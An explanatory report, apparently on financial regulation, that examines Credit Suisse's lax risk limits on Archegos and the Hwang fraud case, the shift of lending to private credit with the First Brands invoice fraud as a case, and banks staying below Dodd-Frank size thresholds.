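Banks had no access to the repository data, but they could have learned something from public filings, because the banks that sold swaps to Archegos had to disclose the shares they held as hedges. Devasabai, Bartholomew and Mourselas, cited by ESMA, estimated from disclosures for the end of 2020 that banks held more than 20 percent of three companies linked to Archegos and more than 40 percent of a fourth. Someone who added up these holdings might have wondered why banks owned so much of a few companies, but the totals would not have shown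 whether the banks were hedging swaps with one client or with many.

### Limits that Credit Suisse let Archegos exceed

Two groups at Credit Suisse monitored Archegos. A risk unit inside the prime brokerage business set margin rates and dealt with the client. A separate credit risk department reviewed Archegos each year and set limits on the bank's potential losses.

One limit applied to "potential exposure", an estimate of the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, after counting the margin Archegos had posted and leaving out the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The other applied to losses in a stress scenario that assumed a sharp fall in markets. According to Credit Suisse's special committee, potential exposure on Archegos's swaps had never exceeded its limit while their margin averaged about 20 percent. After the bank cut the margin rate in 2019, the exposure rose to many times the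 limit.

| Date | Measure | Amount | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Stress loss | Over $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Stress loss | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Stress loss, milder scenario | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

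From late July 2020 until the default, Archegos was over its stress limit almost every week. Staff had some reason to discount the figures for potential exposure, because the bank had changed its calculation method in January 2020 and they doubted the new results for all clients. But the bank had no similar excuse for ignoring the stress tests, which showed the same problem.

At the end of August the business asked the credit risk department to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario it used for Archegos with a gentler one called "Bad Week". The business argued that Archegos held large, easily traded stocks and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The department agreed, and the bank used the gentler scenario until February 2021, but Archegos was still over the limit.

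In January 2021 the bank's credit risk department cut Archegos's internal rating from BB- to B+, which put it in the bottom third of the bank's hedge fund clients. The department also recommended raising the potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed no more than $10 million for a client with that rating. The investment bank's chief risk officer approved the exception, and the stress limit doubled to $500 million.

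The stress tests applied similar shocks across the whole market. The index shorts that the bank encouraged Archegos to add therefore reduced the calculated stress loss, even though they did little to hedge its few large stock positions. The special committee found that the shorts also gave Archegos grounds to expand its positions.

In the summer of 2020, the credit analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that the risk unit was short of reliable people and that those he trusted to have "a backbone" had gone. The unit's head had died that February, and the bank had replaced him with a manager who had spent several years selling the bank's services to Archegos. The supervisor agreed with the analyst, and they raised the matter with the unit, which said it was making progress.

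### A committee created after an earlier default

Credit Suisse had recently suffered a similar failure. In March 2020 another client, the hedge fund Malachite Capital Management, defaulted and cost the bank $214 million. The bank had earned $6.9 million from Malachite over the whole relationship. Malachite traded more complicated contracts than Archegos did, but the bank had fixed both clients' margin at the start and let both clients exceed the same kinds of limits. The same credit analyst had covered both.

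After an internal review, the bank set up a committee of senior investment bank executives to examine clients whose risk was high compared with the revenue they brought in. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. The meeting papers described Archegos's leverage as high for a fund of its type and its large single-stock positions as "chunky". The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes and to bring Archegos back for discussion at a later meeting, but set no deadline for reducing the risk. The two heads of prime brokerage were not members and were not invited.

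The committee did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. In the meantime, the credit risk department had suggested asking Archegos for $1 billion more initial margin. The business refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." It asked for $750 million instead, and Archegos agreed to $500 million. Most of that was excess margin the bank already held, so the agreement brought in little new money, but it stopped Archegos from withdrawing that sum at will.

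The bank's most useful figure was its engineers' February estimate that its ordinary dynamic margining rules would require another $3 billion from Archegos. The engineers gave the estimate to the head of the risk unit, but the special committee found no evidence that he passed it on to the credit risk department. He asked for a proposal based on easier rules, which led to a request for $1.3 billion that Archegos kept putting off.

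At the March meeting, executives learned that Archegos's net long position was over $7 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the next-largest client of that kind. Its $3.3 billion holding in one company was more than 8 percent of that company's freely traded shares. The executives decided to move Archegos to dynamic margining within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million, a twelfth of the engineers' figure. In the five business days before the default, Archegos cancelled three calls about the proposal.

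The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, when it said it could not pay.

### What the banks did not know

Credit Suisse did not know how large Archegos's positions were at other banks, so it could not judge how hard the shares it held would be to sell. But its credit risk department had information from Archegos showing that the firm held concentrated positions in the same stocks elsewhere. In February 2021 the analyst worried that Archegos might have to sell if other banks also raised their margin requirements. His department did not insist on details or tell the March committee about the overlap.

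It is doubtful that Archegos would have given honest details. In July 2024 a jury convicted Bill Hwang of racketeering conspiracy, securities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. The jury found him guilty on 10 of 11 counts, Banking Dive reports, and convicted Patrick Halligan, the chief financial officer, on all three counts he faced.

*Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarizes prosecutors' evidence of two connected schemes. In one, Hwang traded to push up share prices, for instance by buying near the market close so that the day's final price would be higher and the banks would owe Archegos more cash. In the other, Archegos lied to banks about its portfolio. As its positions grew, banks had begun to limit its trading in the stocks it already held, and the lies persuaded them to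 keep trading and lending. Prosecutors counted at least nine banks among the victims.

They also said that when prices began to fall, Hwang tried to support them by buying more. On 23 March 2021, the day after ViacomCBS announced its share sale, he ordered nearly $1 billion of further purchases of ViacomCBS and other stocks. He tried again on 24 March with the cash and trading capacity he had left. Just afterwards, Archegos told its banks that it could not meet their margin calls.

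Two former Archegos employees testified against Hwang and later received three years' probation each. Scott Becker, the chief risk officer, had pleaded guilty to fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Archegos Risk Head Who Testified Against Hwang Avoids Prison* (2025) reports that he told the jury he had been told to lie to banks about the portfolio and about how much cash Archegos had. William Tomita was the head trader. According to Bloomberg's *Archegos Head Trader Who Became Star Witness Avoids Prison* (2025), the judge who sentenced him thought Hwang had entirely directed his trades.

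Hwang's lawyers argued that his trading was legal. According to the news summaries in Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, they got one cooperating witness to agree that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had at one point raised ViacomCBS's share price. This is fair evidence that Archegos did not cause every rise, but it does not rebut the evidence that Archegos lied to banks.

Risk.net's *How banks got caught in Archegos’s web of lies* observes that the banks' risk managers took much of the early blame for the losses, while the fraud charges of April 2022 described banks that were "systematically misled". Both accounts are partly right for Credit Suisse. Its special committee thought it likely that Archegos had deceived the bank, but still concluded that staff had all the information they needed to see how serious and urgent the risk was. The bank also had good reason to check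 what Archegos said, because Hwang's earlier firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and the bank's own credit reviews between 2012 and 2016 had listed "fraud risk" among Archegos's weaknesses.

### Appeals, penalties and lawsuits

In November 2024 a judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $9 billion in restitution. Halligan received eight years in January 2025. Hwang has appealed. He has also asked the court to cancel the restitution order, because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley, one of the victims.

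Accounts differ on whether Hwang is in prison. *Archegos founder Bill Hwang seeks pardon for fraud that cost banks US$10b* (Burton, Natarajan and Eom, 22 January 2026) reported that he was free on bail during his appeal, as did InvestmentNews' *Ex-Archegos risk head who testified against Hwang avoids prison* in September 2025. A Law360 item from December 2025 describes Hwang as "serving" his sentence, but this may only mean that he had been sentenced. The reports of bail are more specific and probably correct.

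Hwang applied for a presidential pardon in 2025. Reuters' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks $12b* reports that the Justice Department lists the request as one for a pardon "after completion of sentence". This label does not show that he has served his time, because the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed the same type of request from prison, according to Gizmodo's *Convicted Crypto Fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried Officially Files for Trump Pardon* (2026).

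Regulators also penalised Credit Suisse for poor risk management. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, which had taken over the bank the month before, $268.5 million, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse's British subsidiaries £87 million. Together the fines came to less than a tenth of what the bank had lost on Archegos, so they gave it little extra reason to be more careful. Credit Suisse had already dismissed many of the employees involved and imposed financial penalties on several.

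Investors who held shares in the affected companies sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, claiming that the banks had sold on inside information as Archegos collapsed. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for the banks on 16 September 2025. As Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) explains, Archegos was not an insider of the companies whose shares it bet on and owed them no special duty of loyalty, so the banks could not be liable for acting on an insider's tip. The banks also had not misused information in breach of a duty to Archegos, because they dealt with it at arm's length as brokers.

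At the hearing in May, the judges had acknowledged that an ordinary investor might find Archegos's hidden positions troubling. They also pointed out that the SEC allows such swaps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025). The ruling leaves other shareholders with little protection when a bank learns before they do that a very large holder is in trouble.

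The Justice Department also investigated whether banks had illegally coordinated their sales of Archegos's positions. It closed that investigation in 2026 without bringing charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank Collusion Probe in Archegos Meltdown Closes Without Charges* (2026).

### If regulators had received every report

If American reporting of single-stock swaps had begun before 2021, the confidential reports alone would probably have changed little. The SEC could have added up Archegos's positions at all its banks and had a much fuller picture than ESMA did. But officials would still have needed to notice Archegos during a few weeks of very rapid growth, find out how much capital it had, and persuade the banks or their supervisors to act. European authorities had part of the information, and there is no sign that they used it in time.

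Public reports would have been more useful, because the banks could have read them. ESMA warns that even extra margin for concentrated positions may have been too low unless each bank knew what Archegos held elsewhere. Suppose ten banks each hold $3 billion of a stock that trades $1 billion a day. A bank that limits its sales to a tenth of daily trading expects to need 30 trading days, and sets its margin accordingly. If the ten banks' combined sales have to stay within that limit, they need 300 trading days.

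A public record would also have made it much harder for Archegos to lie about its holdings, and other investors might have stopped buying shares whose price depended on one firm. The effect on Credit Suisse is less certain. It had not acted on the overlap it knew about, and it feared losing the client. Its senior executives might have acted if they had seen larger numbers, or the bank might have again requested only a small amount of margin.

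### If banks had enforced their own limits

Even with the same reporting gaps and lies, Credit Suisse could have reduced its losses by enforcing its limits. Returning the margin on its Archegos swaps to 20 percent in September 2020 would have required roughly $1 billion more from Archegos. Credit Suisse could have demanded this without knowing anything about other banks' positions, and it would have lost much less whether Archegos paid, reduced its positions or went to another bank.

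If Archegos had moved its swaps elsewhere, other banks might have suffered larger losses. But those banks seem to have required more margin, so the same capital would have supported fewer swaps. Banks other than Credit Suisse lost a total of about $5 billion. There is no public account of their decisions as detailed as the one for Credit Suisse, so it is hard to say how much of this loss they could have avoided with better controls.

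International rules on swap margin would have helped, but they took effect after the default. According to ESMA, they applied from September 2021 to firms with more than $50 billion of relevant exposure, and from September 2022 to those with more than $8 billion. The standard minimum for share swaps was 15 percent, although banks could set a different figure using an approved model. Credit Suisse's margin averaged about 9.4 percent in the week of the default, so the standard minimum would have raised it by more than half. A 15 percent margin would still have let a client hold positions worth more than six times what it posted, and would not have covered the steepest falls of 26 March.

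### If Archegos had told the truth

Honest answers from Archegos would have mattered most at banks that were already trying to limit their exposure. According to prosecutors, Archegos lied because those limits were restricting its trading. If it had told the truth, some banks would probably have refused further trades in late 2020 or early 2021, when its positions were much smaller than at the peak. Without the manipulative trades, share prices would also have risen less, and Archegos would have received less cash for new swaps.

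Honesty from Archegos would have made less difference at Credit Suisse, which already knew the size of its exposure, the inadequate margin and the repeated limit breaches. Even if Archegos had been open about borrowing several times its capital to hold a few stocks, it would still have run out of cash after a large enough fall in their prices, though the banks would have had a better chance to prepare.

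The practical remedy is to give banks a way to check what clients tell them, such as a shared or public record of positions. A new ban on lying to banks would have added little because doing so was already illegal. Adequate margin protects a bank even if its client lies and no regulator looks at the reports, but it does not protect other investors in the same shares.

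## Loans that moved from banks to private credit and other nonbanks

Archegos traded with banks, so regulators could in principle have found its swaps in the banks' records. Loans are harder to trace once a nonbank makes them or buys them from a bank. In one large part of the American corporate loan market, the share of money supplied by nonbanks rose from about 20 percent in 1993 to about 70 percent in 2014. Their share of new home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Private credit funds lend to companies without a bank arranging the loan.

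Bank regulation is the usual explanation for the shift. Two studies have tested it, one on corporate loans and one on mortgages.

### Corporate loans sold by banks short of capital

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, in which several lenders each take a share. These can be term loans, which pay out the full amount at the start, or credit lines, which let the company borrow up to a limit when it needs to. A lender can usually sell its share.

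Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, studied these loans using a confidential register kept by American bank regulators. The register covers loans of more than $20 million involving several supervised institutions, and records who owns each share at the end of every year. Nonbanks' share of term loans grew fastest between 2002 and 2006, before the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis. By 2006, the largest nonbank holders were collateralised loan obligations, which buy corporate loans with money raised by selling securities. Hedge funds, private equity firms and loan mutual funds had caught up by 2014.

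Irani and colleagues compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, because banks short of capital might sell more loans only because they had made worse ones. The borrower is equally risky for every bank that holds a share, so its condition can't explain why some banks sell and others don't.

Banks with less core capital as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets were more likely to sell loans. A bank whose ratio was one percentage point lower was 0.16 percentage points more likely to sell some of its share of a loan during the year. That is a small difference, since banks reduced their holdings in about 37 percent of cases. The effect was 0.5 percentage points for loans that examiners had marked as troubled, which require more capital. It was also larger in years when borrowing was expensive for banks, which is when new capital is hard to raise.

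Credit lines showed no such relation. When banks sold their shares of loans, other banks bought about 92 percent of the credit line shares, while nonbanks bought about 70 percent of the term loan shares. A credit line obliges the lender to provide money at short notice, which banks are better able to do.

Weakly capitalised banks may still differ from others in ways that affect their sales, such as poor risk management. Irani and colleagues therefore studied the introduction of the American version of Basel III, the international capital agreement that followed the crisis. In mid-2012 American regulators proposed rules that differed from the international text on what counted as capital and on the risk weights for property loans. The proposal left some banks unexpectedly short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate loans. Banks with less capital again sold more of their shares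 of corporate loans, and nonbanks bought them. This is the best evidence that capital rules caused some of the movement of loans to nonbanks.

Irani and colleagues don't show that bank capital rules caused most of the rise in nonbanks' share of loans, and they claim only a partial explanation. Across loans, a 2.1-percentage-point fall in the banks' average capital ratio was associated with a 3.25-point rise in the nonbank share. At that rate, capital ratios would have had to fall by more than 30 points to produce the 50-point rise between 1993 and 2014. They couldn't have fallen that far, because even the better-capitalised half of banks had an average ratio of only 17.5 percent. The calculation probably understates the role of regulation, because comparing loans within the same year misses any rule that affects all banks at once. Irani and colleagues also cite work by Neuhann and Saidi that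 attributes some of the nonbanks' growth to deregulation, which had widened the range of business banks could do.

These sales differed from the conduit business before 2007 because banks sold the loans outright to unaffiliated buyers. The loans also stayed in the register, because the bank that administers a syndicated loan reports who owns it, including funds that file nothing there themselves. A loan made by a single private credit fund is not in the register, which only covers loans in which several supervised institutions take part. Direct lending can therefore put a loan outside both the capital rules and the register.

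### Mortgages, regulation and technology

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues examined American home mortgages in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). Nonbanks, especially "fintech" lenders, which take applications online, gained market share quickly after 2007.

Buchak and colleagues studied four increases in the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, changes affecting the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed. Each increase affected some parts of the country more than others, because the banks most exposed to it had more business there. The researchers compared changes in lending across these places and found that banks retreated where the burden rose more, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

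Technology also mattered. Fintech lenders seemed to use different information to set interest rates, and they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Borrowers were apparently willing to pay more for better service, which bank regulation doesn't explain.

Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market that attributes roughly 60 percent of nonbanks' growth to regulation, 30 percent to technology and the remaining 10 percent to other causes. The 2017 working paper put the regulation and technology shares at up to 55 percent and 35 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*.

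The local comparisons are good evidence that heavier burdens drove banks out of some lending. The percentages are less certain because they depend on the model's assumptions about what lenders and borrowers would have done under different rules. "Regulation" is also defined broadly enough here to include lawsuits. In a later model by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, disruptions in the market where lenders sell their mortgages had much larger effects on lending than changes in capital requirements did. That result is about the effects of policy changes rather than the causes of past growth, but it is a reason not to treat capital rules as the main influence on mortgage lending generally.

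Fintech lenders depended almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the American mortgage market. Much of the default risk therefore passed to those two companies. But in the corporate market, the nonbanks that Irani and colleagues studied kept the loans and funded them.

Neither study examines direct lending by private credit funds, and their main data end in 2014 and 2015. Their findings make it plausible that regulation helped those funds grow, but they can't be used to calculate what share of that growth regulation caused.

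### First Brands and its borrowing

First Brands, an Ohio company, made car parts under names such as Fram, Autolite and Trico, and had sales of about $5 billion a year. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. According to CBS News' *First Brands founder Patrick James and brother Edward indicted on fraud charges*, the company had $12 million in its corporate accounts and more than $9 billion of liabilities.

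National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* gives the main types of borrowing described in the first court papers.

| Type of borrowing | Approximate amount | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt | $6.1 billion | The company borrows and records the debt on its balance sheet |
| Special-purpose companies | $2.3 billion | Separate companies borrow, largely against inventory |
| Factoring | $2.3 billion | The company sells its customers' unpaid invoices for cash |
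| Supply-chain finance | $0.8 billion | A financier pays the company's suppliers and the company repays it later |

These amounts can't be added together because the categories overlapped and the papers described them inconsistently. No single document reconciled what First Brands owed, to whom, and against which assets.

All four types of borrowing are common. In factoring, a company might sell a $100,000 invoice due in 90 days to a buyer, called a factor, for $97,000. The factor makes $3,000 if the customer pays, but no customer will pay a fake invoice.

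### What the lenders did not check

Most of the detail about the factoring comes from Martin De Luca, a lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed as examiner. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* describes his interim report of April 2026. First Brands sent factors spreadsheets of invoice data through PrimeRevenue, an online finance platform. The factors typically did not see the invoices or compare the data with the company's records. PrimeRevenue, which nobody has accused of wrongdoing, said it supplies the technology and does not verify invoices.

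Customers also paid First Brands, which was supposed to pass the money on to the factors that had bought the invoices. The company could therefore repay a factor with cash from selling new invoices, without the factor noticing that no customer had paid.

Such a scheme needs ever more invoices. The examiner found that some arrangements cost 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, a company that sells $100 million of fake invoices due in 90 days must then sell about $107 million of new ones to repay the factor. After four rounds, it has about $129 million outstanding without having received any more money to spend. The high rates should also have made the factors wonder why a large company was willing to pay them.

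First Brands executives told the examiner that European factors were mostly regulated banks and often took invoice data directly from a company's accounting system. One executive said that European teams at Citi and BBVA had turned the company down because of concerns about its information. The executives had some reason to blame the American lenders' methods, but if they are right, a lender could have discovered the problem by insisting on better access.

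Investors in the funds were a further step away from the invoices. In February 2026, two companies that had invested $25 million in factoring programmes sued the programmes' manager, Leucadia Asset Management, part of the investment bank Jefferies. They said Leucadia's documents had led them to believe that it controlled customers' payments, when First Brands did. Jefferies called the claims specious.

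### Missing money and assets pledged twice

Charles Moore, who became interim chief executive of First Brands after its bankruptcy, alleged in November 2025 that at least $2.3 billion of invoice financing was based largely on forged invoices. He attributed another $2.3 billion of debt to inventory the company had pledged more than once, Global Trade Review reported. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands New CEO Says Managers Admit Firm Faked Invoices* (2025) covers his testimony that month.

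If two lenders each advance $50 million against the same $60 million of inventory, each may believe its loan is well secured, even though together they have lent $100 million. Neither can discover this from its own records, just as none of Archegos's banks could see the firm's swaps with the others.

Funds can also buy invoices that turn out to be fake. *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures* reports that First Brands' managers later investigated about $3.0 billion of invoices the company had sold and could not match roughly $2.5 billion of them to sales of goods. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Funds Sue First Brands Over $60 Million Receivables Sale* (2026) reports that one group of funds had bought more than $60 million of invoices that the company now said had never existed. The funds sued for a first claim on the company's remaining receivables.

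Raistone, a factor, alleged in October 2025 that First Brands had collected $1.9 billion from customers and failed to pass it on. When Raistone asked whether the company had received that money, First Brands' lawyers answered, "We don't know," according to Octus, a credit news service. If most of the invoices matched no sale, customers may never have paid much of the $1.9 billion.

Prosecutors charged First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward in January 2026. Bloomberg's *First Brands Founder Charged With Fraud That Wiped Out Billions* reports that the charges cover inflated invoices, collateral pledged two or three times, and debts hidden from lenders. Prosecutors also allege that money financiers sent to an intermediary to pay suppliers went to First Brands instead. The brothers pleaded not guilty. Patrick James has blamed financiers' "predatory" practices, which the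 lenders deny.

| Claim | Who made it | Standing in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About $2.5 billion of sold invoices matched no sale | The company, December 2025 | The company's own investigation |
| $2.3 billion of debt came from pledging inventory more than once | Charles Moore, November 2025 | Allegation |
| Factors suffered widespread fraud | Court's examiner, April 2026 | Interim conclusion |
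| The James brothers deceived lenders | Federal prosecutors, January 2026 | Criminal charges, which both deny |

Trucks, Parts, Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy* reports that two other executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating with prosecutors. Their pleas are strong evidence of fraud but do not establish who directed it. The examiner also identified $720 million of transfers to Patrick James or entities connected with him. James replied that the report ignored about $600 million that had gone back to accounts First Brands could use.

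The examiner may never finish his work. He had spent his $7 million budget, and in June 2026 the judge refused to raise it to $10 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe* (2026). In August the judge rejected the company's plan for paying creditors, which relied heavily on money from future lawsuits. Cohen and Clark's *First Brands* puts the remaining cash at about $143 million, against nearly $6 billion of secured debt. On 1 September the judge converted the remaining cases to Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidating a company. He said his ruling on the plan did not decide the fraud claims.

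Tricolor, an American car dealer and lender, is a similar but separate case. *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, accuses its founder and three others of systematically defrauding its lenders. In both cases, prosecutors allege that lenders relied on false information from the borrower.

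### Which reports would have helped

A rule requiring factors to report their holdings would not by itself have exposed the fake invoices, because the factors would have copied false figures from First Brands' spreadsheets into their reports. A shared register of pledged assets would have been more useful because it could show two lenders claiming the same inventory. But it would miss a fake invoice sold only once, unless someone also asked the customer whether it owed the money. National Law Review recommends both confirming invoices with customers and giving each asset a unique identifier that works across all of a borrower's lenders.

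Reports on total borrowing could have helped First Brands' senior lenders. Prosecutors say the company assured them that it had no off-balance-sheet debt while related companies borrowed billions against its inventory. If the inventory lenders had reported those loans to a database that other lenders could search, the senior lenders could easily have disproved the assurance. As with Archegos, a confidential report to a regulator would have helped only if an official noticed the discrepancy.

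### How banks stay exposed

Banks can give up a loan and still finance the lender that replaces them. Irani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kim, Plosser and Santos of corporate lending after American supervisors pressed banks to tighten their standards. Nonbanks increased their lending, and may have funded the increase by borrowing from banks.

A loan to a fund is usually safer for a bank than the same amount lent directly to the fund's borrowers, because the fund's investors take the first losses. Suppose a fund makes $100 million of loans, using $40 million from investors and $60 million from a bank. If the loans lose 20 percent of their value, the investors lose $20 million and the bank loses nothing. If the bank had lent its $60 million directly, it would have lost $12 million. If the loans lose half their value, the bank loses $10 million through the fund, compared with $30 million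 directly.

The bank is left with the severe losses, which are also the hardest to estimate. If the fund had instead bought $100 million of invoices and only a sixth were genuine, as First Brands' figures suggest was true of its invoices, the fund would collect about $17 million and the bank would lose about $43 million of its $60 million loan. The bank could also be lending to several funds with claims on the same company, and would need details of each fund's holdings to find out.

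Banks were exposed to First Brands in several ways. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists multiple banks as well as direct lenders among those allegedly deceived. First Brands' largest factor, the nonbank Katsumi Global, sold some of the company's invoices to ING Belgium and Bank ABC. Global Trade Review's *Katsumi owed over US$1.7bn from First Brands bankruptcy* puts Katsumi's own claim at about $1.75 billion, roughly three-quarters of what First Brands owed factors.

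Banks also tend to keep the credit lines after nonbanks have bought the term loans. If nonbank lenders refuse to renew a company's loans in a crisis, the company may draw on its bank credit line, and the bank would then be lending more to a borrower that other lenders have stopped funding.

### Funds with locked-in capital

Many private credit funds hold their investors' money for years, whereas bank depositors can withdraw theirs at short notice. The funds can therefore wait for their loans to be repaid, and if the loans fail, investors bear the losses rather than a deposit insurer. On this view, moving long-term loans from banks to funds makes a financial crisis less likely.

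Corporate loans in 2008 give this view some support. Irani and colleagues recorded who owned each loan just before the crisis and followed the loans through it. Loans with more nonbank ownership fell further in price and were less likely to be renewed, and companies did not make up the difference with other syndicated loans. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher accounted for about 19 percent of the average fall in loan prices during 2008.

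The damage was worst where nonbanks' funders could withdraw their money quickly, as at hedge funds and broker-dealers. Well-capitalised banks and nonbanks with more stable funding were able to buy loans during the crisis, but not enough to offset the shock. A nonbank's funding therefore seems to matter more than its legal form. But nonbanks as a group made the crisis worse for their borrowers, which is evidence against the broader claim that moving loans out of banks lowers risk. Irani and colleagues do not say whether the shift was good or bad overall, because they did not measure the benefits nonbanks may also have brought, such as cheaper credit.

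A fund with locked-in investors can still face a run by its lenders. The bank in the example above might refuse to renew its $60 million loan, and the fund would have to sell some of the loans it holds quickly to repay the bank. Other funds let investors leave early. Irani and colleagues cite research by Goldstein, Jiang and Ng showing that investors in corporate bond funds tend to withdraw after poor performance, especially when the funds hold assets that are hard to sell.

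Locked-in capital also doesn't protect against bad or fraudulent loans. It may limit the harm by preventing forced sales, but the factoring firms that bought fake First Brands invoices had lost their money whether or not their investors could withdraw.

To judge how much safer private credit is than bank lending, regulators would need to know how much each fund has borrowed, from whom, and how soon its lenders and investors can demand their money. Because of the data gaps the Financial Stability Board found, supervisors often have to rely on estimates.

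## Financial firms that stay just below a size threshold

A lender can avoid bank rules by not being a bank, and a firm can avoid rules that begin at a set size by staying below it. Some AI laws also use size thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, on asset thresholds in American bank regulation, describes a single-number threshold as objective, transparent and hard to get around. The drawback is that duties jump at that number, which gives firms near it a reason to stop growing. Economists can estimate how many firms do this but usually can't identify them.

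### The bunching method

Bunching is an excess of firms just below a threshold, compared with the number expected without the threshold. To measure it, a researcher sorts firms into narrow size bands and counts them. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, where firms may have changed their behaviour. The curve gives the expected number of firms in the omitted bands, and subtracting this number from the actual number gives the excess.

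Suppose there are 40 firms just below a threshold and the curve predicts 25. The excess is 15 firms, which is 60 percent of the predicted number and 37.5 percent of the actual number. Researchers use both percentages, so results from two papers may not be comparable.

Chance could produce some excess of firms just below a threshold. If firms' sizes were unrelated to one another and the average count just below the threshold was 25, a count of 40 or more would occur about once in 300 tries. But many studies count the same firms every quarter, so 40 observations might be only 10 firms counted four times each, which would make chance a more plausible explanation.

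Firms may also bunch below a threshold because managers like round numbers or because another rule begins at the same size, or the bunching may only appear because the curve fits badly. Researchers check whether firms bunched there before the rule existed, and whether they bunch at round numbers where no rule begins. They can also look just above the threshold, where about 15 firms should be missing if the rule caused the bunching. The number missing above need not exactly match the excess below, because some firms avoid a rule by merging or by leaving the stock market.

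### Banks near $10 billion

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank with more than $10 billion of assets faced examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a cap on the debit card fees it charges merchants, and annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe downturn. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by two New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics, compared bank sizes in roughly the five years before and after the Act. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) used about 40,000 quarterly observations of American banks from 2001 to 2019.

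| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Share of observations between $9 billion and $11 billion that were below $10 billion | 48% | 77% |
| Share of observations just below $10 billion followed by four quarters above it | 15% (25 of 167) | 7% (16 of 217) |
| Banks just above $10 billion for every 100 just below | 109 | 42 |

Alvero and colleagues found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the bunching just below the size thresholds. Liberty Street Economics reports no similar shift among slightly smaller or larger banks. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks.

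The amount of bunching also gives a rough idea of what the rules cost. A bank stays below the threshold only if staying small costs it less than complying. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the largest bank to stay below $10 billion would otherwise have had about $10.97 billion of assets. In their model, staying small costs this bank about 0.4 percent of its profit, calculated as 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d), where d = ln(10.97/10) ≈ 0.093.

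The bank gives up almost 9 percent of its assets to avoid a small compliance cost because, near its preferred size, it earns almost nothing on the last loans it adds, as it has to pay more to attract each extra dollar of funding. A small cost can therefore cause a lot of bunching just below the threshold.

Alvero and colleagues estimate that the Act's size-based rules cost a bank with $50 billion of assets a total of about $4.2 million a year, or 0.52 percent of profit. They cite two industry surveys that gave 1.8 percent and 9.9 percent, but suspect that banks exaggerate their costs in surveys to win lighter rules.

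The estimate of 0.4 percent of profits may be too low. Liberty Street Economics cites work by Fed economists suggesting that the debit card cap alone costs banks with more than $10 billion in assets a total of about $10 billion a year. For that to be 0.4 percent of their profits, they would have to earn $2.5 trillion a year, many times what American banks earn. The model may leave out some of the costs of staying small, such as losing customers to a growing rival. Banks near the threshold may also depend less on card fees than the largest banks do.

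### What happened when the threshold moved

At $50 billion, the Act added stricter capital and liquidity requirements, more stress tests and annual plans for winding up the bank if it failed. Liberty Street Economics found too few banks near this threshold to determine whether banks avoided it. Alvero and colleagues had more years of data and found bunching there.

A 2018 law raised the minimum size for these stricter standards from $50 billion to $100 billion, as Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Visual Memorandum*. Regulators then added further thresholds at $250 billion and $700 billion. The 2018 change gave economists an unusually good test of whether the rules had led banks to stay below $50 billion, since that was still a round number but no longer a threshold for large-bank rules.

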